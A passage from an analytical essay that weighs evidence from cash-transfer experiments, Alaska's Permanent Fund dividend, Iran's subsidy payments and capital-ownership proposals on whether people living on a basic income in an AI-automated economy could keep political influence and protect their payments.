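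Smaller effects are harder to exclude. If 40 percent of each group would have voted anyway, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 3.7 points between groups of this size. Accounting for people's past voting can narrow that margin, but a trial with 3,000 participants could still miss a change of 2 or 3 points in either direction. The trial is good evidence that $1,000 a month does not cause many voters to stop voting.

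In interviews, almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political activity, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. One recipient started going to political events, but because of a friend she had made while volunteering at a health clinic. Others had stopped following politics because it upset them, and people in the comparison group gave the same reason.

Defenders of basic income hope that free time would let people organise. Vivalt and colleagues found that the payments reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one or two hours a week, and that recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. An hour or two a week is little time to organise a campaign, so the study is only a weak test of what people would do with entire weeks free.

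Recipients came to like their state governor slightly more, although governors had nothing to do with the money. The researchers think this is because people in a better mood feel warmer towards whoever is in office. If a UBI had the same effect, it might make voters a little more forgiving of a government that was neglecting them. There is also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for government help, which does not fit Calnitsky's expectation that a payment creates its own supporters.

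But these recipients were getting a private gift that everyone knew would end, so they had no reason to vote to keep it and no politician to blame when it stopped. The payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023, so the 2022 midterms were the only national elections in the period. OpenResearch suggests that where government payments have changed people's politics, this may be because people credit or blame the government for the payments, not because they have more money.

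### Unemployment benefit without conditions

In Finland the government itself paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58, from January 2017 to December 2018. This was about the same as the unemployment benefit they would have received, but they kept it if they found a job or stopped looking for one. About 173,000 others stayed on the ordinary benefit, which they could lose if they failed to apply for jobs or attend programmes.

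For people who remained out of work, the experiment therefore changed the rules attached to the payment but barely changed its amount. In *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024) matched participants to electronic voting records, which covered 655 recipients and 53,867 people in the comparison group. In the municipal elections of April 2017, turnout was 36 percent in the comparison group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. The true effect probably lies between zero and 6 points.

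They expected the effect to be strongest among people who vote sometimes, because campaigns to get people to the polls usually work best on them. They used age, education, occupation and other details to predict how likely each person was to vote, and then estimated the effect for each group:

| Predicted likelihood of voting | Turnout without basic income, 2017 | Effect in 2017 local elections | Effect in 2019 national election |
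|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 20% | −1.1 points | −4.2 points |
| Middle half | 35% | +6.5 points | +4.9 points |
| Highest quarter | 54% | −1.0 points | −1.0 points |

Chance could explain the figures in the top and bottom rows, but probably not those in the middle row. The effect lasted for a while after the payments ended, since the 2019 election took place more than three months later. By the 2021 local elections it had shrunk to 3.3 points, a difference that chance could explain.

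If extra income were the cause, the effect should have been strongest among people who found jobs, because only they had more money than before. Yet turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017 and did not rise among those who had jobs for that long. These subgroups are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In a survey, recipients reported more trust in parliament and politicians than the comparison group did, and a stronger sense that they could influence society, but only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group responded.

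Hirvonen and colleagues conclude that the lack of conditions probably made the difference. This fits Pettit's worry about the power of benefits officials, since people who no longer had to satisfy them seem to have felt more like citizens. It may also explain why the results in Finland differed from those in Texas and Illinois. The American trial gave people far more money without changing how the state treated them, while the Finnish trial mainly changed that treatment. The results may not conflict at all, though, because the American trial could have missed an effect of 2.9 points.

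Of all the people in these studies, the Finnish recipients who stayed unemployed came closest to living on a UBI without work, and they did not become passive. But turnout was higher among employed people in the same districts, at 63 percent, and the basic income closed about a tenth of the gap between the unemployed and the employed. Much of the remaining gap reflects differences in age and education, and some of it may come from losing work, which a payment doesn't restore.

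### Growing up with the payment

Payments that last two or three years can't show how people are affected by receiving money all their lives. Since the late 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared casino profits among its members, with no conditions. At the time of the research, each adult received about $4,700 a year. A separate mental health study had followed several hundred Cherokee and other children in the area since 1993, so researchers could compare families that began to receive the money with neighbours that did not.

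Randall Akee and colleagues matched these families to voting records in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*. The payments did not change whether parents voted, but children from poorer families became about 9 percentage points more likely to vote as adults. Education may be part of the reason, since earlier work on the same families found that the poorest children stayed in school longer, and educated people vote more.

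The result for children matters more than the result for parents in an argument about the distant future, because the fear is that people who grow up on a UBI, with no memory of bargaining power, will not bother with politics. The Cherokee evidence suggests otherwise, but it comes from a small group and a payment too small to live on. The children also grew up where staying in school led to better jobs. If schooling made them vote, the effect might be weaker in a country where education no longer led to work, and would disappear if governments stopped paying for schools, as Carvalho fears.

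### Alaska's annual dividend

Alaska has the payment that most resembles a UBI. In 1976 its voters approved a Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties. Since 1982 the state has paid an annual dividend from the fund to everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children, with no means test or work requirement. The first dividend was $1,000, and most since then have been between $300 and $2,000. That is too little to live on, but the money usually arrives about a month before the November elections, which makes it useful for studying turnout.

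Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about Alaska, partly because they have studied different payments and made different comparisons:

| Payment | Comparison | Estimated effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Annual dividend | Alaska and the other states, before and after 1982 | 8 points higher in 1982, or 18 after adjusting for other differences |
| Annual dividend | Elections held after larger and smaller dividends | 1.4 points higher in elections for governor if the dividend is 10 percent larger |
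| Monthly bonus for older residents | People whose first cheque came just before or just after the 1976 election | 10 to 20 points lower |

The comparison sets Alaska alone against other states and uses only two earlier elections, those of 1978 and 1980. Other changes in Alaska could also have affected turnout. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980, and oil money was attracting new residents. In November 1982 Alaskans also voted on whether to pay for moving the state capital and whether to end rural residents' priority in hunting and fishing, two of the most heated questions in the state's politics. Some of them would have voted without a cheque. An 18-point increase in turnout from a $1,000 payment is too large to believe, but a smaller one is plausible.

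Measuring how turnout changes with the size of the dividend avoids some of these problems, because the size has depended mainly on how well the fund's investments did. James, Rivera and Smith (2022), in *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout*, found that a 10 percent larger dividend ($180 more) raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect came mostly from poor, young and minority voters. James and colleagues found little sign that the money made it easier to get to the polls, and think it made poorer people less apathetic.

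The Alaskan result can't apply to a much larger payment. At the same rate, the $12,000 a year that recipients in Texas and Illinois received would have raised turnout by more than 90 percentage points. Something other than purchasing power must explain the effect. Every Alaskan receives the dividend at about the same time, the news covers it, and candidates for governor have argued over its size since the state began cutting it. A cheque that arrives a month before the election could remind people that they have something at stake. But Alaska elects a governor only every four years, so the estimate depends on few elections.

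The finding that payments reduce turnout comes from an early draft, *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?* (Mahdavi 2019), which studied Alaska's Longevity Bonus rather than the dividend. The bonus paid $100 a month to people aged 65 or over who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. Officials sorted applications into numbered batches and did not process them strictly in the order they arrived, so similar people who applied at about the same time could receive their first cheque on either side of the 1976 election.

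Mahdavi matched applications to 448 registered voters. Those who got a cheque before the election were about 10 points less likely to vote. Among the 83 people closest to election day, the gap was about 20 points. In Fairbanks, 12 of the 20 people who had received a cheque voted, compared with 30 of the 35 who had not.

The method is clever, but the numbers are small, and Mahdavi had no records of how the same people had voted before. More importantly, everyone in the comparison was about to receive the bonus, so the study measures only the effect of getting a first cheque a few weeks early. Mahdavi suggests that someone with new money might go hunting or take a holiday instead of voting, and would be as likely as anyone else to vote once the novelty had passed. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about people who have received a payment every month for years.

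Evidence from Brazil is closer to the results for the dividend. The town of Maricá, near Rio de Janeiro, uses oil royalties to pay its poorer residents about $35 a month in a currency that only local shops accept. Araújo compared it with other towns and found that turnout rose by about 3 points. Rentier state theory predicts lower turnout in both places, since both governments hand out oil money. The sizes of these effects are unreliable, but apart from the first cheques of 1976, none of the payments seems to have reduced turnout.

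### Losing the work

These studies measure the effects of gaining money, but recipients of a UBI in a world of labour-replacing AI would also have lost their work. The classic study of losing work is *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal", 1933) by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village that depended on a textile mill, and after the mill closed, about three-quarters of the village's families had nobody in work.

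People became less active when they had more free time, although the researchers had expected them to use it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The Social Democratic party lost about a third of its local members. Subscriptions to the party's main newspaper fell by 60 percent, despite a reduced price for the unemployed, while a paper with more entertainment lost only about a quarter of its subscribers.

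The apathy in Marienthal looks like the passivity that critics of basic income predict, but people there were also very poor. Their relief payments were tiny and ended after a fixed period, and officials stopped one man's payments because he had earned some money playing the harmonica. The families that coped best had 34 schillings a month for each adult, while the most apathetic had 19. A secure and unconditional payment would have removed some of the causes of their apathy, though the study cannot show how much difference that would have made.

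Modern research confirms that unemployed people vote less. In *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (2020), S. Erdem Aytaç, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found that this effect is stronger when few people are out of work. When unemployment is low, parties tend to ignore the issue, and people without jobs are more likely to blame themselves and become depressed. When it is high, opposition parties blame the government, which makes unemployed people angry and more likely to vote. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky reported in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014) that higher unemployment in an area goes with higher turnout across its population.

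This is encouraging for the early years of mass job losses, when anger would be widespread and politicians would have reason to use it. It is less encouraging for later decades, because parties might stop blaming anyone for a situation that had come to seem normal. *Off to a Bad Start* (2017), by Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff, showed that people in Germany who are unemployed early in adult life develop less interest in politics, and that the gap lasts. Unemployment later in life had no such effect. Young people who now struggle to find a first job in occupations exposed to AI may therefore be more at risk of disengaging from politics than older workers who lose their jobs.

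Pensioners vote at high rates, so not having a job cannot by itself explain political apathy, though many pensioners still have contacts from their working lives. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people several things besides pay, including a daily structure, contact with people outside the family and a sense of shared purpose. These can also draw people into politics, because colleagues and unions ask them to take part.

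Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India about what they get from work beyond pay. Jacobs is a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs and asked what they would do if they lost the job but received an income in its place:

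| What workers mainly value | Share of workers | Most distinctive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 79% would choose leisure or travel |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 51% would volunteer or care for others |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% | 55% would start a business or look for another job |

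Most people would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. For that fifth, a UBI would not make up for losing their job. Both shares were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual workers.

Volunteering could lead people into politics, as it did for the recipient who met her friend at a clinic. But people often overestimate themselves when they predict what they would do. Recipients in Texas and Illinois worked a little less and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Workers who value recognition might be the most frustrated, because many of them would look for another job, and under link 1 few jobs would be worth having.

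Jacobs also found signs that losing work could make people politically angry rather than passive. Respondents who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system is rigged, and this link was strongest among those who valued their work for more than the pay. The survey cannot show which belief came first. Believing the system is rigged could lead someone to protest, to vote for a party that wants to dismantle it, or to stop voting, and only some of these responses would help protect a basic income.

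### Voters without jobs in a working economy

All the recipients in these studies lived in an economy that still needed workers. Most of the Americans had jobs, the Finns were supposed to find them, and Alaska and North Carolina had many employers. Recipients knew people who belonged to unions or complained about their taxes. The studies therefore can't show how people would behave if none of their friends had worked for twenty years. They also measure how much people take part in politics, not how much influence they have.

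Recipients in Finland's basic income experiment voted more and trusted parliament more, but support for the scheme within the governing coalition faded soon after it began, and the government let it end after two years as planned. The 2,000 recipients were too few to save it. Even if all of the roughly 175,000 people in the experiment had received the basic income and voted 2.9 percentage points more often, they would have cast about 5,000 extra votes in an electorate of more than 4 million.

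Low turnout is a serious weakness for a minority living on benefits, but it would not stop a large majority from winning elections. Suppose that people without jobs who live on the payment vote at 36 percent, the rate among Finland's unemployed, and everyone else votes at 63 percent, the rate among its workers. If those living on the payment are a fifth of the electorate, they cast only about 13 percent of the votes. If they are four-fifths, they cast about 70 percent.

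## How a payment could be protected

A payment can be cut sharply even when its recipients are a large enough majority to win elections. More than 600,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents receive the annual dividend from the state's oil fund, yet in 2026 they got less than a third of what the formula in state law would have paid. Nearly every voter has an interest in the dividend, so its history is a good test of link 4, the claim that recipients cannot defend a payment that others have a motive to cut.

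### Alaska's dividend

According to an article from the Robert Schalkenbach Foundation, Jay Hammond, the governor behind the scheme, wanted every Alaskan to have a stake in the fund so that no politician could dismantle it without losing votes. This seemed to work for more than thirty years, during which the legislature paid residents the amount set by the formula, roughly half of the fund's average yearly income over the previous five years. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends, and 83 percent said no.

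After oil prices collapsed, Alaska Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of the money for the 2016 dividend, reducing it from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but it never held a vote.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 constitutional amendment that created the fund had made the dividend automatic. The court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a special purpose, because its drafters wanted each legislature to decide what to spend. The 1976 amendment made an exception for oil money going into the fund, but the judges found no exception for the fund's income. Spending the fund's principal would require another amendment, but the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding". The judges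 also cited their 2006 ruling that a governor could veto the Longevity Bonus, a monthly payment to older Alaskans, even though a statute required the state to pay it.

Legislators now choose the amount each year:

| Year | Paid to each resident | Amount under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,080 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | about $2,930 |
| 2019 | about $1,600 | nearly $3,000 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,800 |
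| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,900 |

The formula amounts for 2016 and 2018 are each year's payment plus the back pay that Walker's successor proposed (Alaska Public Media, 2019). Those for 2025 and 2026 come from Fortune (2025) and *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026), a column by a campaigner against the cuts. The 2026 payment includes $200 that the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices. *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever after inflation. The first dividend was also $1,000, which would be roughly $3,400 in today's money.

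Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election on a promise to pay the full dividend and return what people had lost. He also wanted to put the dividend in the constitution, but no such amendment has passed. In 2019 he vetoed money for the state university and other services, and public anger led to a campaign to recall him. iNFOnews reported that he then accepted a dividend of about $1,600. Organizers eventually dropped the recall campaign, and Dunleavy won again in 2022 against several opponents, including Walker.

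Alaska's legislators have approved larger Permanent Fund dividends in election years since 2020 (Brooks, 2025, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). Residents received $3,284 in 2022, including about $650 for energy costs, and $1,312 in 2023 (Juneau Empire, *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*). High oil prices contributed to the 2022 payment, but the pattern suggests that voters have some influence over the amount when an election is near.

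Walker ran for governor again in 2026, proposing to end the programme with a final payment of $10,000 to each resident (Stone (2026), *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That money would earn $500 a year if invested at 5 percent, half the current dividend. Walker was not among the four candidates in November. Bernadette Wilson, who wanted to follow the formula, got 28.1 percent of the vote. The Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won with 50.8 percent (Bickerton (2026), *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). In a debate he had argued for constitutional protection against overspending, so that the state could afford a lasting dividend (Davis (2026), *Recap*). Democrats did well nationally because of the cost of living and the Iran war, so the result is weak evidence of what Alaskans want done about the dividend.

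Voters have not restored the full dividend partly because the money now pays for other things they want. In 2018, legislators began using the fund's earnings to run the government, and Brooks reports that the earnings now cover 50 to 60 percent of state operations in an ordinary year. A larger dividend would therefore mean new taxes or less money for schools and health care.

Cutting the dividend instead of bringing back an income tax takes a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. In 2026 the payment was about $2,700 a person less than the formula called for, or $10,800 for a family of four. That is 27 percent of income for a family earning $40,000 and 2.7 percent for one earning $400,000. The economist Matthew Berman, whom Keithley quotes, called the cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Keithley claims that they cost 80 percent of families more than the alternatives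 would. If so, most voters would gain from an income tax that paid for a larger dividend. But politicians who promise the full dividend, such as Dunleavy and Wilson, have usually wanted lower spending too, so voters who want both the dividend and public services have had few candidates to choose from.

Alaska's experience supports link 4 fairly well. Within ten years, recipients lost about two-thirds of the dividend set by the formula, even though most of them had jobs as well as votes. People with only votes would presumably find such cuts no easier to resist. But the dividend supplements wages, and people who lived on a payment would have far more reason to vote on that issue alone, as American pensioners did when Ronald Reagan tried to cut early retirement benefits. Also, no governor or legislature has abolished the dividend in more than forty years.

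### Inflation in Iran

Alaska's politicians have to make their cuts in public, but Iran's government cut the real value of its payment by leaving the amount unchanged while prices rose. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of fuel, bread and other goods that it had long subsidised. To compensate, it paid almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time and more than a quarter of the median income per person.

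Nothing linked the payment to prices. The rial collapsed as other countries tightened sanctions, and in 2012 and 2013 inflation was above 30 percent. In 2014 a new government asked people who did not need the money to give it up, but only about 2.4 million of more than 70 million recipients agreed. The government later removed some richer families but did not dare to end the programme. By early 2022 prices had risen about tenfold, and the payment of 455,000 rials was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate. That May the government raised it to 3 or 4 million rials for most people, because it was ending another subsidy, on imported food and other basic goods, and expected prices to jump.

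The number of recipients seems to have protected the programme's existence but not the value of its payments. Iranians also became poorer in those years, but by far less than nine-tenths, so a weak economy explains only part of the payments' loss of value. Iranian voters had less power to resist that loss than Alaskans, because unelected clerics decide who may run for president.

A law can protect a payment from inflation by raising it automatically with prices. Social Security pensions in the United States have risen this way since 1975, so politicians who want to reduce them have to vote for a cut. Without this rule, inflation of 3 percent a year would reduce the buying power of $1,000 to about $410 in thirty years. But linking a payment to prices would not give recipients a share of economic growth, and richer households and firms could still outbid them for land and housing.

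### Funding that depends on wages

Automation could also remove the source of funding for a payment. The Swiss government worked out in detail how the country might fund the 2016 proposal, which required 208 billion francs a year, about a third of national output.

Most of the money would come from wages. People earning more than 2,500 francs a month would hand over the first 2,500 and receive the same sum back as basic income, so their income would not change. People who earned less would hand over all their pay. These deductions would raise about 128 billion francs a year. The basic income would also replace some existing benefits, which would save 55 billion, leaving 25 billion to find from higher taxes or spending cuts. Automation would change those figures:

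| Billions of francs a year | Everyone keeps their job | Half of earners lose their jobs | Nobody has earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductions from earnings | 128 | 64 | 0 |
| Savings on existing benefits | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Still to find | 25 | 89 | 153 |

The true gap would be larger, because workers' contributions also pay for many existing benefits. The country need not be poorer, since machines might produce as much as the workers had. But the income would go to the machines' owners, who would get back only a small part of what they paid in. In the original plan, most people who paid in would get the same sum back, so they would have little reason to want a lower payment.

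The Swiss plan would have put the right to a basic income in the constitution but left the amount and the funding to ordinary law. Alaska's fund, by contrast, invests around the world and could keep earning money even if every job in the state disappeared, but residents have no constitutional right to any of the money.

### Ownership instead of a grant

Several proposals would give people part of the wealth itself. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, ranks such schemes by how much control they give people over capital. Donations from rich owners give the least control, followed by a UBI. A public wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and pays out the returns, ranks higher, and universal basic capital, which gives citizens shares of their own, ranks highest. In the most extreme version, citizens could also switch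 off some of the machines they owned.

Sam Altman's move from cash towards ownership fits this ranking. Knight reports that in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Altman favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI. He was interested in ownership before he came to doubt cash. In 2021 he proposed that large companies give 2.5 percent of their value each year, in shares, to a fund that would distribute cash and shares to every adult.

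In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that wealth alone "can prove fleeting" if governments later withhold it. They propose giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out.

These schemes differ in who could take the asset away, whether people could sell it, and whether they could hurt anyone by withholding it:

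| Design | Who could take it away | Could people sell it? | Would withholding it hurt anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | The legislature, by voting or by ignoring inflation | No | Recipients have nothing to withhold |
| Public wealth fund | The legislature, by spending the returns on something else | No | Only the state could use the fund's power as a shareholder |
| Individual capital accounts | A government willing to confiscate property | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Hardly, because the machines would keep running |
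| Universal basic compute | The state, or the company that runs the data centres | Probably | Hardly, unless the operator had to leave it idle |
| Computing power with a personal key | Anyone who could override the lock or replace the chips | They could lease it | Yes, if many people did so and computing power was scarce |

**Public wealth funds.** Trammell and Ho rank a public wealth fund above a UBI partly because the state could vote as a shareholder and would receive dividends even if a company moved abroad. This would help against companies that avoid tax, but link 4 is about a government that stops paying its own citizens. They write that such funds give more control to "the citizenry, or at least the state", but state control doesn't guarantee that citizens are paid. Alaska's fund holds $83 billion, or about $112,000 for each resident. Spending 5 percent of it a year would provide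 $5,600 each, but the state paid residents only $1,000 in 2025 and spent most of the rest on services.

A fund would also have to be enormous to support everyone. At Norway's spending rate of 3 percent, paying every American $1,000 a month would take a fund of more than $130 trillion, well above the value of all companies listed on American stock exchanges. An economy transformed by AI might produce that much wealth, but somebody would have to transfer it to the fund.

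If each citizen owned shares directly in an individual account, the government could not redirect the income through its annual budget. But large American companies pay out a little over 1 percent of their share price in dividends each year, so a person would need about $1 million in shares to receive $12,000 a year. A company can also decide not to pay dividends, and small shareholders would struggle to reverse that decision.

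People given shares might also sell them. In 1992 Russia's government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising so fast that the voucher's face value of 10,000 roubles soon bought very little, and many poor people sold their vouchers cheaply for cash. A small group of businessmen and managers ended up with much of the country's industry.

When Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971, it gave about 80,000 people shares in new Native-owned companies and banned them from selling the shares until 1991. In 1987 Congress extended each company's ban until its shareholders voted to end it, and the regional companies have kept theirs. Selling restrictions can therefore keep ownership widespread for more than fifty years, but owners cannot sell their shares when they need cash.

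Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to do more than pay a UBI and let people buy shares if they want security: some people would save too little, the state might manage investments more cheaply, and widespread ownership protects people other than the owner. For the third, they cite the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership also protected the owners' neighbours from oppression. If capital ownership works the same way, people who thought only of themselves would buy too little capital, because part of the benefit would go to others. But it is hard to see how ordinary shares would provide this protection, since shareholders who sell in protest only transfer their shares to someone else, and the company keeps operating.

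**Computing power.** Universal basic compute would give people something that firms need, but a fixed amount would quickly lose value. If the price of a given amount of computing halved every two and a half years, an allowance worth $1,000 a month would be worth about $60 a month after ten years. People would instead need a share of the country's total computing power, which the government or the companies would have to keep renewing as chips wore out. Altman runs a company that sells AI services and would presumably benefit if the government made computing power the basis of everyone's income, which is a reason to ask who would run the data centres, though not a reason to reject the idea.

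Hendrycks and his co-authors come closest to proposing a replacement for the leverage of labour. They compare withholding computing power to workers withholding their work. However, they give the idea only a few sentences in a paper mostly about national security, and do not explain how it would work.

One person's refusal to lease computing power would achieve little, because a firm could rent the same amount from somebody else at the market price. Suppose citizens held keys to 30 percent of a country's computing power and a fifth of them refused to lease their share. Firms would lose 6 percent of the total, which would hurt if they had no spare capacity. The refusers would lose their rent, but a UBI would let them hold out for longer, like the strike fund that Erik Olin Wright described.

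People who needed money might sign away their keys on a twenty-year lease and lose the power to refuse, so the law would have to keep leases short. New chips are a greater danger. If the total doubled every year and the new chips had no locks, the citizens' 30 percent would fall below 1 percent within five years. The government would have to keep requiring locks on new chips and resist adding an override. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to contain features that help governments track them, and a government that could order manufacturers to add those features could also order them to add an override.

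A shutdown could also cut off hospitals or the power grid, and the public would blame whoever had caused it. Trammell and Ho's switches would go further by letting people stop or even destroy equipment they owned. They acknowledge that this might sound cartoonish and would bring "immense risks" for critical infrastructure, but include the idea to show what the strongest possible control would look like.

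### Property, enforcement and timing

Giving people property does not solve the commitment problem, because shareholders also depend on the state being willing to enforce ownership. In late 2010 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary told about 3 million members of private pension funds to move to the state system or lose their future state pension rights. About 97 percent moved, and the state took over more than $10 billion of their savings. Parliament had just limited the constitutional court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. Having individual accounts did not protect these people's savings, and neither did the jobs that most of them had.

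Even so, confiscating property is usually harder than cutting a grant. Many constitutions require governments to pay compensation, and rich people have reason to object if a government starts seizing shares, because they own shares too. The Hungarian government avoided much of this difficulty by targeting one kind of account. A country that wanted to protect its citizens' capital grants could give them the same legal status as other private capital.

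Trammell and Ho think the fear that nobody will support people without useful labour may be "too fatalistic", since nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people. They describe how this could continue even if only a wealthy minority paid tax. Each rich person would pay because the others' taxes funded a legal system that punished anyone who did not. But the wealthy might renegotiate, or a shock might disrupt the arrangement, so Trammell and Ho can see why people would want a stronger guarantee. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine are more pessimistic and advise readers to worry about "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power".

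If every protection needs a willing state, people should try to win protection while the state still needs them. Trammell and Ho expect technology to offer more ways of distributing control over machines, but warn that the range of politically possible ones may begin to shrink. Alaska's history supports acting early. Voters protected the fund's principal in 1976, before most of the oil money arrived and before any public service depended on it, and the protection has lasted. They did not protect the dividend then, and by the time Walker cut it, the state had other uses for the money.

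The Swiss vote suggests that people with jobs see little need for such protection, so a gradual start might be easier to win. A government could begin with a small fund or account, set its rules in the constitution and add money as AI profits grew, so that most of the cost would come later.

The Alaska Native land settlement is an example of people using their leverage while they had it. Powerful oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, but they could not build a pipeline across the state until Native land claims were resolved. The settlement, reached three years later, gave Alaska Natives 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, held by companies whose shares their families still own.
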